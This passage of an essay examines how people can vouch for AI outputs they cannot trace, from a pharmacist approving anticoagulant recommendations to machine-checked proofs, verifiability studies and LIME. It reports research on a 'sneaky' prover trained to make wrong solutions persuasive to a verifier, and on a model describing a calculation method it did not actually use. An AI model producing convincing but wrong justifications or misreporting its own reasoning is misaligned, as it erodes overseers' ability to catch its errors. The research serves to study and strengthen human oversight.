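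If the output is wrong and the pharmacist said she had followed the steps, one of them is probably bad, and an investigator can ask her why she accepted it. If she said that the system was reliable, the error hardly counts against her, because a reliable system can still be wrong in, say, 5% of cases. The investigator would have to look instead at how the hospital tested the system and what the pharmacist could see that night.

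### What approval adds

A statement can be true and still be no use to the patient. To find out what a signer's approval adds, let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The signer rejects a share *d* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones, and approves the rest. Wrong outputs that she approves then make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs, and right outputs that she approves make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The share of approved outputs that is wrong is therefore:

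*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Approval is evidence that an output is right only if this share is below *e*. That requires 1 − *d* to be smaller than *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). Subtracting *e*(1 − *d*) from both sides and dividing by 1 − *e* leaves 1 − *d* < 1 − *f*, so *d* must be greater than *f*. The signer has to reject wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

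The table gives some invented signers who all use a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Signer | Wrong outputs she rejects (*d*) | Right outputs she rejects (*f*) | Share of approved outputs that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Rejects at random | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Checks fairly well | 60% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Checks very cautiously | 90% | 40% | 0.9% |
| Distrusts the wrong outputs | 10% | 20% | 5.6% |

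If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the signer who checks fairly well rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. Of the 875 she approves, 20 are wrong. This cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.3%, but she rejects about three right recommendations for every wrong one. That is probably worthwhile if a rejection only means that a doctor takes another look, but it may not be if a bleeding patient stays on apixaban as a result.

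A signer who rejects recommendations at random adds nothing, but a hospital that audits approvals by counting rejections can't detect this. The signer who checks fairly well rejects 12.5% of all recommendations, and so would someone who rejected one in eight at random. The hospital can tell them apart only if it finds out which recommendations were wrong, including some of those they approved.

The error rate also has to come from cases like the one being decided. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time overall but 20% of the time for patients who have just had an operation. If the same fairly good checker catches the same share of errors among them, 10% of the recommendations she approves for these patients will be wrong. That is half the error rate of unchecked recommendations for these patients, but still twice the rate of unchecked recommendations overall.

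### Relying on what someone else knows

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends a practice among people that is very similar to a pharmacist's reliance on the system's track record. Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layperson has none, but the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief is rational, even if he couldn't understand the expert's reasons. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Hardwig adds that a layperson who insisted on thinking everything through himself would end up with worse beliefs, so he should usually defer.

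Experts defer too, and scientists were signing results they couldn't trace long before AI systems wrote any. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Around 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then split into five groups to analyse them. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper came about, but they all put their names to it.

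According to Hardwig, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it and each member should say "we know" instead of "I know". *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) takes up the first option and proposes how believing on trust can amount to knowledge.

Hardwig's claim that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the expert's conclusion is harder to accept. He argues that the case for the conclusion gets no stronger when the layperson learns that an expert has evidence for it. The obvious objection is that learning this should make the layperson more confident, just as a recommendation from a system that is usually right should make the pharmacist more confident. Hardwig replies that if two experts disagree, the layperson's trust in one of them is no argument against the other, and only the trusted expert's own evidence is. He adds that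 it matters little whether we call the layperson's reasons "evidence", provided we accept that they depend on the expert's reasons.

AI differs from the physics paper in that dependence. Hardwig thinks a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A puzzled co-author could, in principle, find the colleague who had produced a number and ask about it. If the pharmacist follows an untraceable recommendation, the chain leads to the people who tested the system on other patients, and none of them has any evidence that this man is bleeding. Their testing can still make her belief perfectly reasonable, just as testing justifies our trust in thermometers, but it doesn't give her anyone to ask when the recommendation looks odd.

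The pharmacist also differs somewhat from Hardwig's layperson because, although she is a layperson about neural networks, she is an expert on anticoagulants and the patient is relying on her. He assumes that her reasons are about his own case. If she only has reasons to trust the system, he is relying on her trust in it without knowing it. This seems to me the best argument for recording which of the three statements a signer is making.

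### A proof that nobody can read through

Mathematicians faced an early version of this problem with the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite set of cases, still far too many for any person to work through. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check them, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

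In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, which means going through all of it and seeing that it works. Tymoczko thought their proof had a gap, which they had filled with the result of a well-designed experiment. In his view, mathematicians who accept the theorem rely partly on evidence about how a computer behaved.

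Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof, so a new way of checking doesn't change what a proof is. Kempe's proof is another reason not to put too much weight on surveying, since people could survey it and it was wrong. I think Tymoczko was right that an individual mathematician in 1976 could say the computer part of the four-color proof was reliable, but not that she had followed it. But it doesn't follow that the theorem was less certain than one with a long proof on paper. *Proofs Versus Experiments* also records complaints that the proof lacked structure and elegance. However certain a theorem is, a reader who can't follow its proof doesn't learn from it why the theorem is true.

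Computers can now check the reasoning in a proof. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. Georges Gonthier used a similar program, Coq, for the formal proof of the four-colour theorem he published in 2008.

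When someone runs a proof checker on a proof that no human has read, she confirms the result by an extremely reliable method, though she can't say that she followed the steps. This gives her much stronger grounds for accepting the result than knowing that the author is usually right. She still has to read the statement of the theorem to make sure it is the one she wanted.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

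In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs, with no uses of "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and stated that an AI model had generated the arguments. This is a reasonable attestation by an institution, because the company could check every proof.

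A later release was much larger and much less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the error, while other reports credit outside experts.

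Checking has been slow since then. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The figure comes from OpenAI's repository and may leave out recent additions. Infobae also reports further corrections to manuscripts whose conclusions didn't hold. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code contain errors, possibly serious ones.

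Dividing the three withdrawals by 722 would not give an error rate, because OpenAI withdrew those three manuscripts in the first day, when most of the manuscripts had not been read carefully. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help outsiders judge its track record, especially if OpenAI included any wrong proofs it had discarded.

Whether a manuscript's conclusion is traceable depends on the reader, even though every proof consists of steps. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician told of a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. For that colleague, the conclusion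 is untraceable. A ten-page explanation on the pharmacist's screen would also be untraceable for her if she had only two minutes to read it.

### What the checker leaves to people

A Lean proof can also be correct but prove something different from what people think it proves. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, and published both a written proof and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, compared the two and found that they don't match. For one lemma, an intermediate result, the Lean version proves a weaker statement than the written one. The Lean versions of results also often need stronger assumptions than the written versions.

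The mismatch between the Lean code and the written paper probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician can say that the checker confirmed the result, but not that it confirmed the steps in the written paper. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new program for checking formal proofs, notes that acceptance of a formal proof doesn't establish "that it is the proof of the text". It proposes comparing the text and the code piece by piece, matching each lemma in the text to a declaration in the code.

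One blog disputes what another OpenAI result proves. In October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code and then the manuscript. According to the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee's assessments of the existence proof mainly check that the Lean statements match the claims in ordinary language. An earlier post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that OpenAI had proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem doesn't accept unless the solver also proves further properties. The blog is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its objection would stand even if all the code were correct.

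The checker confirms that the theorem follows from the axioms, and the physicists vouch that the formal theorem matches the English statement. Somebody still has to judge whether the theorem answers the original question. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean for "this man should stop apixaban", so a hospital can't get confirmation that strong, but it can divide up the vouching in a similar way.

### Dividing the attestation

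One person is seldom well placed to claim both that the system is reliable on cases like this and that this case is no exception. The pharmacist can't establish from a single patient that the system is reliable. The hospital can, by testing it on many patients and following up on what happened to them, but its managers can't see that this man had an operation on Monday, which might make him an exception.

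So the hospital could sign for the system's reliability and the pharmacist for its fit to this patient. The hospital would state which patients it tested the system on, when, which version it used, and how often the recommendations were wrong. The pharmacist would state that this patient is like those the hospital tested, that the data are his and up to date, and that she sees no sign that he is an exception. The hospital would be at fault if the tests were poor, and the pharmacist would be at fault if she missed the operation. She could do her part only if the hospital told her what it had tested, so a badge reading "validated" would not be enough.

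The hospital would also have to define what it means by "reliable". Bleher and Braun discuss a proposed "digital tumour board" for breast cancer, which scores radiation, surgery and drug treatment for a patient and lists similar past cases. Its developers trained it on doctors' earlier decisions, so it might be very good at predicting what doctors would choose but less good at picking the treatment that works best. A hospital that had tested only how well it predicts doctors' choices shouldn't vouch for its ability to pick the best treatment.

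Bleher and Braun also warn that spreading responsibility can produce a bystander effect, in which everyone leaves it to somebody else to act. A divided attestation risks this if the pharmacist assumes that the hospital has dealt with errors and the hospital assumes that she will catch them. It helps if people state what they are not vouching for. For example, Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on its October release warned that the group's involvement did not validate the results.

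Ng and Ng would object to dividing the attestation. They hold that the person who accepts the conclusion remains accountable for it and must examine the evidence closely enough to make the judgement their own. I don't think a pharmacist who has never seen the test data should have to vouch for it. But the objection does expose a weakness, which is that a divided attestation doesn't require anyone to say that stopping apixaban is right for this man. If the system is reliable and the patient is typical but the recommendation is still wrong, both signers have made true statements and nobody is at fault.

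With an error rate of 5%, this will happen regularly. The hospital could promise in advance to answer for such cases and compensate the patients. Where an error would be very serious, it could refuse a divided attestation and require the pharmacist to follow the steps or confirm the result herself. To know whether her approval adds anything in the remaining cases, the hospital would have to measure how often its pharmacists reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. A pharmacist can't work this out herself, because she seldom learns which of her approvals were mistakes.

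## What makes an explanation checkable, and how can that be measured?

An explanation is checkable if it helps the signer tell whether the particular output in front of her is right or wrong, so that she can reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. Many explanations look informative but don't help her do this. For example, the pharmacist may read that falling haemoglobin accounted for 45% of the recommendation to stop apixaban, but she would read much the same line whether the man was bleeding internally or had only lost blood during his hip operation.

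### Checking a path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023, revised 2024) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the decision-maker verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld consider someone who, like a signer, receives a recommendation about a single case and makes the final decision. They judge success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

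Their main example is a maze. A person has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system answers yes or no. Given only the answer, the person must either solve the maze, which makes the AI pointless, or trust the AI blindly. If the system also highlights a path, the person can trace it. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is yes, however unreliable the system is. The person has to ignore the path and solve the maze unaided only if the path fails this check.

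Fok and Weld compare the highlighted path to a certificate in computer science. For a family of yes-or-no problems called NP-complete, nobody knows a fast general method of finding a solution, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. One such problem is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a finished colouring, which is the certificate, only requires looking at each link once. The analogy is loose, since a computer can solve a maze quickly, but people take much longer to search a maze than to follow a highlighted path.

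A certificate supports only one of the two answers. If the highlighted path runs into a wall, the person learns only that this path fails, and another path might still work. No path could support the answer "no", but in an ordinary flat maze, an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit would prove that there is no way through. Similarly, a link to a scan that shows a bleed would confirm to the pharmacist that the man is bleeding, but a link to a normal scan would not rule out a bleed somewhere else.

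Changing the question can also make an explanation less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person has to say which is closest. Fok and Weld predict that a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that the shortest paths to all three exits would. They don't report testing this, and the second prediction seems too optimistic, because a person can compare the three paths but can't tell from them whether a shorter one exists. The decision about apixaban is more like this version of the maze than the original. Evidence of a bleed supports stopping the drug, but the pharmacist also needs to know how likely a stroke is without it, and whether a lower dose would be better than either stopping or continuing.

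### When highlighted words are enough

Whether people can check an explanation depends on the task as well as on the kind of explanation. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer praises the special effects early on but concludes that the film was terrible. Highlighting the praise would show why the system misclassified the review, but a reader who looked only at the highlights would also think the review was positive.

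An explanation of this second kind can still reveal an error. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld think such explanations seldom expose errors in practice, because systems often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A system can also be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the stray mark may be rejecting a correct one. Even if she avoids that error, she still has to read the scan from scratch.

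Some outputs can't be verified when the signer sees them. No explanation can show a judge today whether a defendant will reoffend next year, since that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Similarly, the pharmacist is better able to check a statement that the man is bleeding now than a prediction that he will bleed within six months. She could check only the grounds for the prediction.

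### Do the experiments support the theory?

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. For each, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether people using the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 cases, they record neither. Most of these used feature attributions, for tasks such as predicting income or spotting fake reviews. In three more cases, people using the AI did better than both, although the explanations did not enable verification. People also did better than both when they saw only a recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The remaining five cases are the only clear successes and the only ones in which Fok and Weld classify the explanation as enabling verification. One used mazes and the others used trivia, factual or multiple-choice questions.

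The match is so neat that the classification may be circular. Fok and Weld give no procedure for deciding whether an explanation enables verification, and they were classifying experiments whose results were already public. They count rationales for trivia questions as enabling verification, but not rationales for stock price predictions or logic questions. Two of the experiments asked multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld decided that the interactive rationale in one enabled verification but the ordinary rationale in the other did not. That may be correct, but someone who had seen the opposite results could have defended the opposite classification.

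The theory is also nearly true by definition, since someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones will decide better. Fok and Weld admit that it may look self-evident. Their more informative claims are that common explanations rarely let people check an answer and that many tasks don't allow such a check whatever the explanation. The 21 failures fit these claims but have another possible cause. If an AI is far more accurate than the people it advises, as it was in many earlier studies, people working with it will struggle to outperform the AI alone, even with good explanations.

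Researchers could avoid the circular reasoning by classifying explanations before the main experiment. They might time how long people take to confirm a right answer and to refute a wrong one with each explanation, then use different people in the main experiment. The maze result is the most convincing of the five because anyone can see in advance that following a path is easier than finding one.

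### Two ways for a decision to be hard

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) provides a partly independent test. In its experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI model suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong. They measured how hard each one was by how much participants disagreed about it when they had no AI, so a biography counted as easy if nearly everyone chose "surgeon".

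On the easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong suggestion less often than people who saw only the suggestion. The difference shrank as the biographies got harder, and highlights no longer helped on the hardest. This pattern was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the differences within the easy, medium and hard groups were not significant on their own. Even on the easy biographies, people with highlights chose the wrong answer more often than people without any AI. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues think that people check an AI's suggestion against their own answer, so highlights are of little use to people who don't have one.

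This seems to conflict with a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which explanations reduced overreliance on the harder mazes, but the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A big maze takes a lot of work to search, although the solution is obvious once someone points it out. An ambiguous biography is short and easy to read, but several answers are plausible. An explanation can save someone the search, but showing which words the model relied on can't make an ambiguous case clear.

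The pharmacist could face either difficulty. If the deciding fact is on page 60 of the man's record, a link to it will save her a long search. If she has read everything and the evidence is finely balanced, a list of what influenced the system will probably not help. Herbert faces this second difficulty in choosing between several strong applicants. The participants in the biography experiment were lay people, but an expert with no clear view of her own may have the same trouble.

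### Judging the signer and judging the explanation

The definition of overreliance used so far is what Fok and Weld call outcome-graded, meaning that a person relies on an AI appropriately if they accept its right recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, which instead requires the person to accept a recommendation when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

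Their main objection to grading by outcomes is that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI gives both the same advice, but only one borrower repays. Grading by outcomes implies that the loan officer should have trusted the AI in one case and distrusted it in the other, though he had no way to tell them apart. Or suppose a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Deferring was sensible even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case. The radiologist who deferred could defend his choice in the same way.

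Someone who knows only that the AI has a better record than they do should always defer to it, and will then do exactly as well as the AI. To do better, they need to know something about the case. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow can override it there and leave it on elsewhere. A doctor who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and look harder at the patients it clears. A checkable explanation is another source of information about the case.

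The strategy-graded standard is fairer to the signer, but a pharmacist could also meet it by signing everything unread if the system is much better than she is. Her approval would add nothing, even if her strategy is sensible. It is therefore reasonable to judge a signer by her strategy and an explanation by outcomes over many cases.

Outcome-graded reliance can still misrepresent how well people decide. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses among 1,000 labels for a picture and is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI's explanations let both of them always tell when it is right, so they accept those answers and otherwise choose for themselves. With the AI, Avery is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases and Blake in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but Blake is still wrong nearly half the time. The example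 also shows that people can benefit from an AI that is usually wrong if they can check its answers.

### A score for justifications

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to measure whether the justifications that language models write help readers judge the answers. Raters, who can be people or AI models, decide whether an answer is right, seeing only the question and answer in one condition and also the model's justification in the other. The method then sorts the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. The balanced verifiability score is the raters' accuracy with the justification, averaged across the four groups.

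The table shows two raters who get nothing from the justifications.

| Answer | Verdict without the justification | Accuracy of a rater who accepts everything | Accuracy of a rater who repeats the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Accepted | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A rater who accepts every answer will be correct 90% of the time. But the score gives the 100 wrong answers as much total weight as the 900 right ones, so this rater gets (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the same as a rater who tosses a coin.

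The score is closely related to the earlier condition for an approval to add anything. With *d* and *f* again standing for the rates at which the rater rejects wrong and right answers, each now averaged over its two cells, the score is:

[2*d* + 2(1 − *f*)] / 4 = 1/2 + (*d* − *f*)/2

The score is above 0.5 exactly when *d* is greater than *f*. The invented signer who checked fairly well and the one who checked very cautiously would both score 0.75 if their rates were the same in both cells, because *d* exceeds *f* by 50 percentage points for each. Yet the cautious signer let far fewer errors through. A hospital would have to decide for itself which kind of mistake is worse.

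A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justifications helped. A rater who ignores them and judges every answer afresh, with an 80% chance of being correct each time, will be right about 80% of the time in every cell and score about 0.8. Because the score partly measures the rater's own ability, it is safer to use it to compare different justifications with the same raters and answers.

### What makes justifications easier or harder to check

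Zhu and colleagues used three AI models as raters to test the justifications of seven others on questions in mathematics and general knowledge. More accurate models tended to get lower scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.569. Llama 4 Maverick was one exception. On a harder set of maths problems, it was right 90% of the time and had the highest score of all.

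The low scores come mainly from the wrong answers, which raters often accepted when a strong model had justified them. This could mean that strong models write more persuasive justifications for their mistakes. But their mistakes may also be harder to spot whatever the justification, because strong models solve the easier problems that weaker models get wrong. Strong models are also right up to 98.5% of the time, so they make few mistakes on 200 questions, and their scores for wrong answers are based on very little data.

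Zhu and colleagues also followed two models through their training, including preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of response that people prefer. For one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, they looked at wrong GSM8K answers that raters had accepted without a justification. With the justification, raters correctly rejected 71.7% of them before preference training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removed cues that would have revealed the errors. This is only one result on one set of questions, and the model's overall score rose at this stage on the other three sets.

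The results for the whole of Tulu's training are more worrying for a signer. Raters rejected about 80% of the untrained version's wrong GSM8K answers and about 74% of the finished model's, averaged over the two cells for wrong answers. The share of right answers they accepted rose from about 67% to 94%. This gain raised the overall score even though raters got slightly worse at catching errors, so someone who signs mainly to catch errors should look at the cells separately.

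Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, a more formal style and a shorter version. All three lowered the score for every model they tested on GSM8K and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. They also rewrote the answers in which a model had least confidence to sound uncertain. This usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and hedging every answer often worked as well as hedging selectively, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong.

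Adding information from outside the original justification worked better. For maths, a model compared the answer with several alternatives and pointed out where they differed. This raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083 for three models on two sets of problems, but it did not reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger AI model checked each claim, and the rewritten justification included a note beside any claim the checker marked as wrong or unverifiable. This raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086. The second method partly replaces the reader's judgement with the checker's, so it depends on the checker's accuracy. For the pharmacist, the equivalent would be a note that the latest blood sample seems to belong to another patient, which she could not have learned from any rewording of the original rationale.

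Almost all these results come from AI raters. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 university students, who judged competition-level maths answers. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be due to chance. The results give no sign that the justifications helped people who could solve the problems themselves. The AI raters agreed only moderately with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

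### Training models to write checkable answers

A developer could also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

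Kirchner and colleagues then trained models in a game based on a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it plays the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions when it plays the "sneaky" role. In the next round, a new verifier trains on these solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the prover has to convince the new verifier.

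The aim is a verifier that accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones, even those designed to deceive it. This is stricter than a high average *d*, because a signer with a good average may still miss one kind of error every time. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and its solutions became easier for contractors to judge. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The sneaky prover's mistakes also seemed to become harder for contractors to spot, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed.

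Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by using two models. The solver learns only to get answers right, and the translator rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer. During training, the translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing. On a test set of maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did no human study. They suggest that the older method may also have done badly because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

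A translated solution doesn't show how the solver found the answer, but Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision.

### Many small checks or one big one?

A signer who can't check a long argument all at once may be able to check parts of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a review in which a person repeatedly asks a language model for details and checks them. The person accepts the claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. Unlike earlier theories of this kind, this one allows for the person sometimes making mistakes while checking.

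In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and does contain a conflict, an organiser who checks one requirement at random has at least a 1% chance of finding a violation. The model can't reduce this chance by arguing well, because it doesn't choose what she checks. If the schedule violates ten requirements, 30 random checks will find at least one violation about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it violates only one, they will find it only about 26% of the time, so random checks are a poor way to find a single serious error.

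Extra checks also create more chances for mistakes. Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and every mistake makes her reject a good schedule. She will complete 30 checks without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰), so she will reject almost half of the good schedules. Smaller checks are worthwhile if they are easy enough that she makes far fewer mistakes in total. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work through an example in which five small checks of a matrix calculation keep both kinds of error low enough, while redoing the whole calculation with the same effort does not. They assumed how demanding each task would be, and their simulations used only language models, so how reliably people would carry out such checks is still unknown.

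Their guarantee also requires a known chance that each check will expose a false claim. That chance can be known for a schedule because somebody can list all its requirements. The pharmacist can't calculate how much assurance three successful checks give her, because nobody can list everything that would have to be true for a man to stop apixaban. She can still choose which entries in his record to open instead of relying on the system's links, which won't include the hip operation if the system overlooked it.

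## Does it matter whether the explanation shows how the model really reached its answer?

A faithful explanation describes how the model actually reached its output. The pharmacist may not need one, because she can open the man's record and look for a bleed without knowing which entries influenced the system. An explanation can be faithful without being checkable, and vice versa.

| | Checkable | Not checkable |
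|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A program highlights the path it found through a maze, and a person traces the path to the exit. | A classifier labels an animal "wolf" and highlights the snow behind it, which is what the label depended on. |
| **Not faithful** | A language model gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59 and describes carrying the one, though it added the numbers another way. | A hiring system ranks April low because of her postcode and gives "poor fit with the team" as the reason. |

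The wolf example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then predicted "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. The highlighted snow accurately shows what the classifier relied on, though snow is a bad reason to label an animal a wolf. But a real wolf in the snow would get the same highlights as a husky in the snow, so someone who couldn't tell the animals apart wouldn't learn which label was wrong.

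The highlights were still useful for judging the classifier as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards.

A model can explain its answer with a sound argument that it did not use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, calculated a sum. It combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for numbers "near 36" and "near 60". When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. Anyone can confirm the answer by that method, even though the model did not use it.

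### How LIME can misdescribe a model

LIME approximates a model around a single case in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a document or greying out patches of a picture.
2. It runs the original model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are more like the original case.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to those outputs.

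The weights in the simple model are the explanation. If *f*(*z*) is the original model's output for an altered copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's output and π(*z*) is the weight of that copy, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

while using no more than a set number of inputs, such as ten words.

The result can mislead if the original model doesn't behave like a weighted sum even near this case. Suppose a system recommends stopping apixaban only if haemoglobin is falling and kidney function is poor. Let *h* be 1 if haemoglobin is falling and *k* be 1 if kidney function is poor, with each 0 otherwise. A simplified LIME that gives the four combinations equal weight would fit *g* = −0.25 + 0.5*h* + 0.5*k*, and the pharmacist's screen would show "Falling haemoglobin: 50%. Kidney function: 50%." If she then found that the kidney result belonged to another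 patient, she might think that half the system's case for stopping remained, when the system would not have recommended stopping without that result.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that some behaviour can't be described in the terms an explanation uses. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", a list of important patches can't express that, because the colour covers the whole image. The copies are also a random sample, so two runs on the same patient can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty and warns users not to overlook it.

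Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found over 90% of them. They also point out that the software can measure how well LIME's approximation fits the model being explained and show this to the user. But people mostly want LIME for complex models, where nobody has a list of the right inputs to compare with its explanation.

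### Can a language model report its own reasons?

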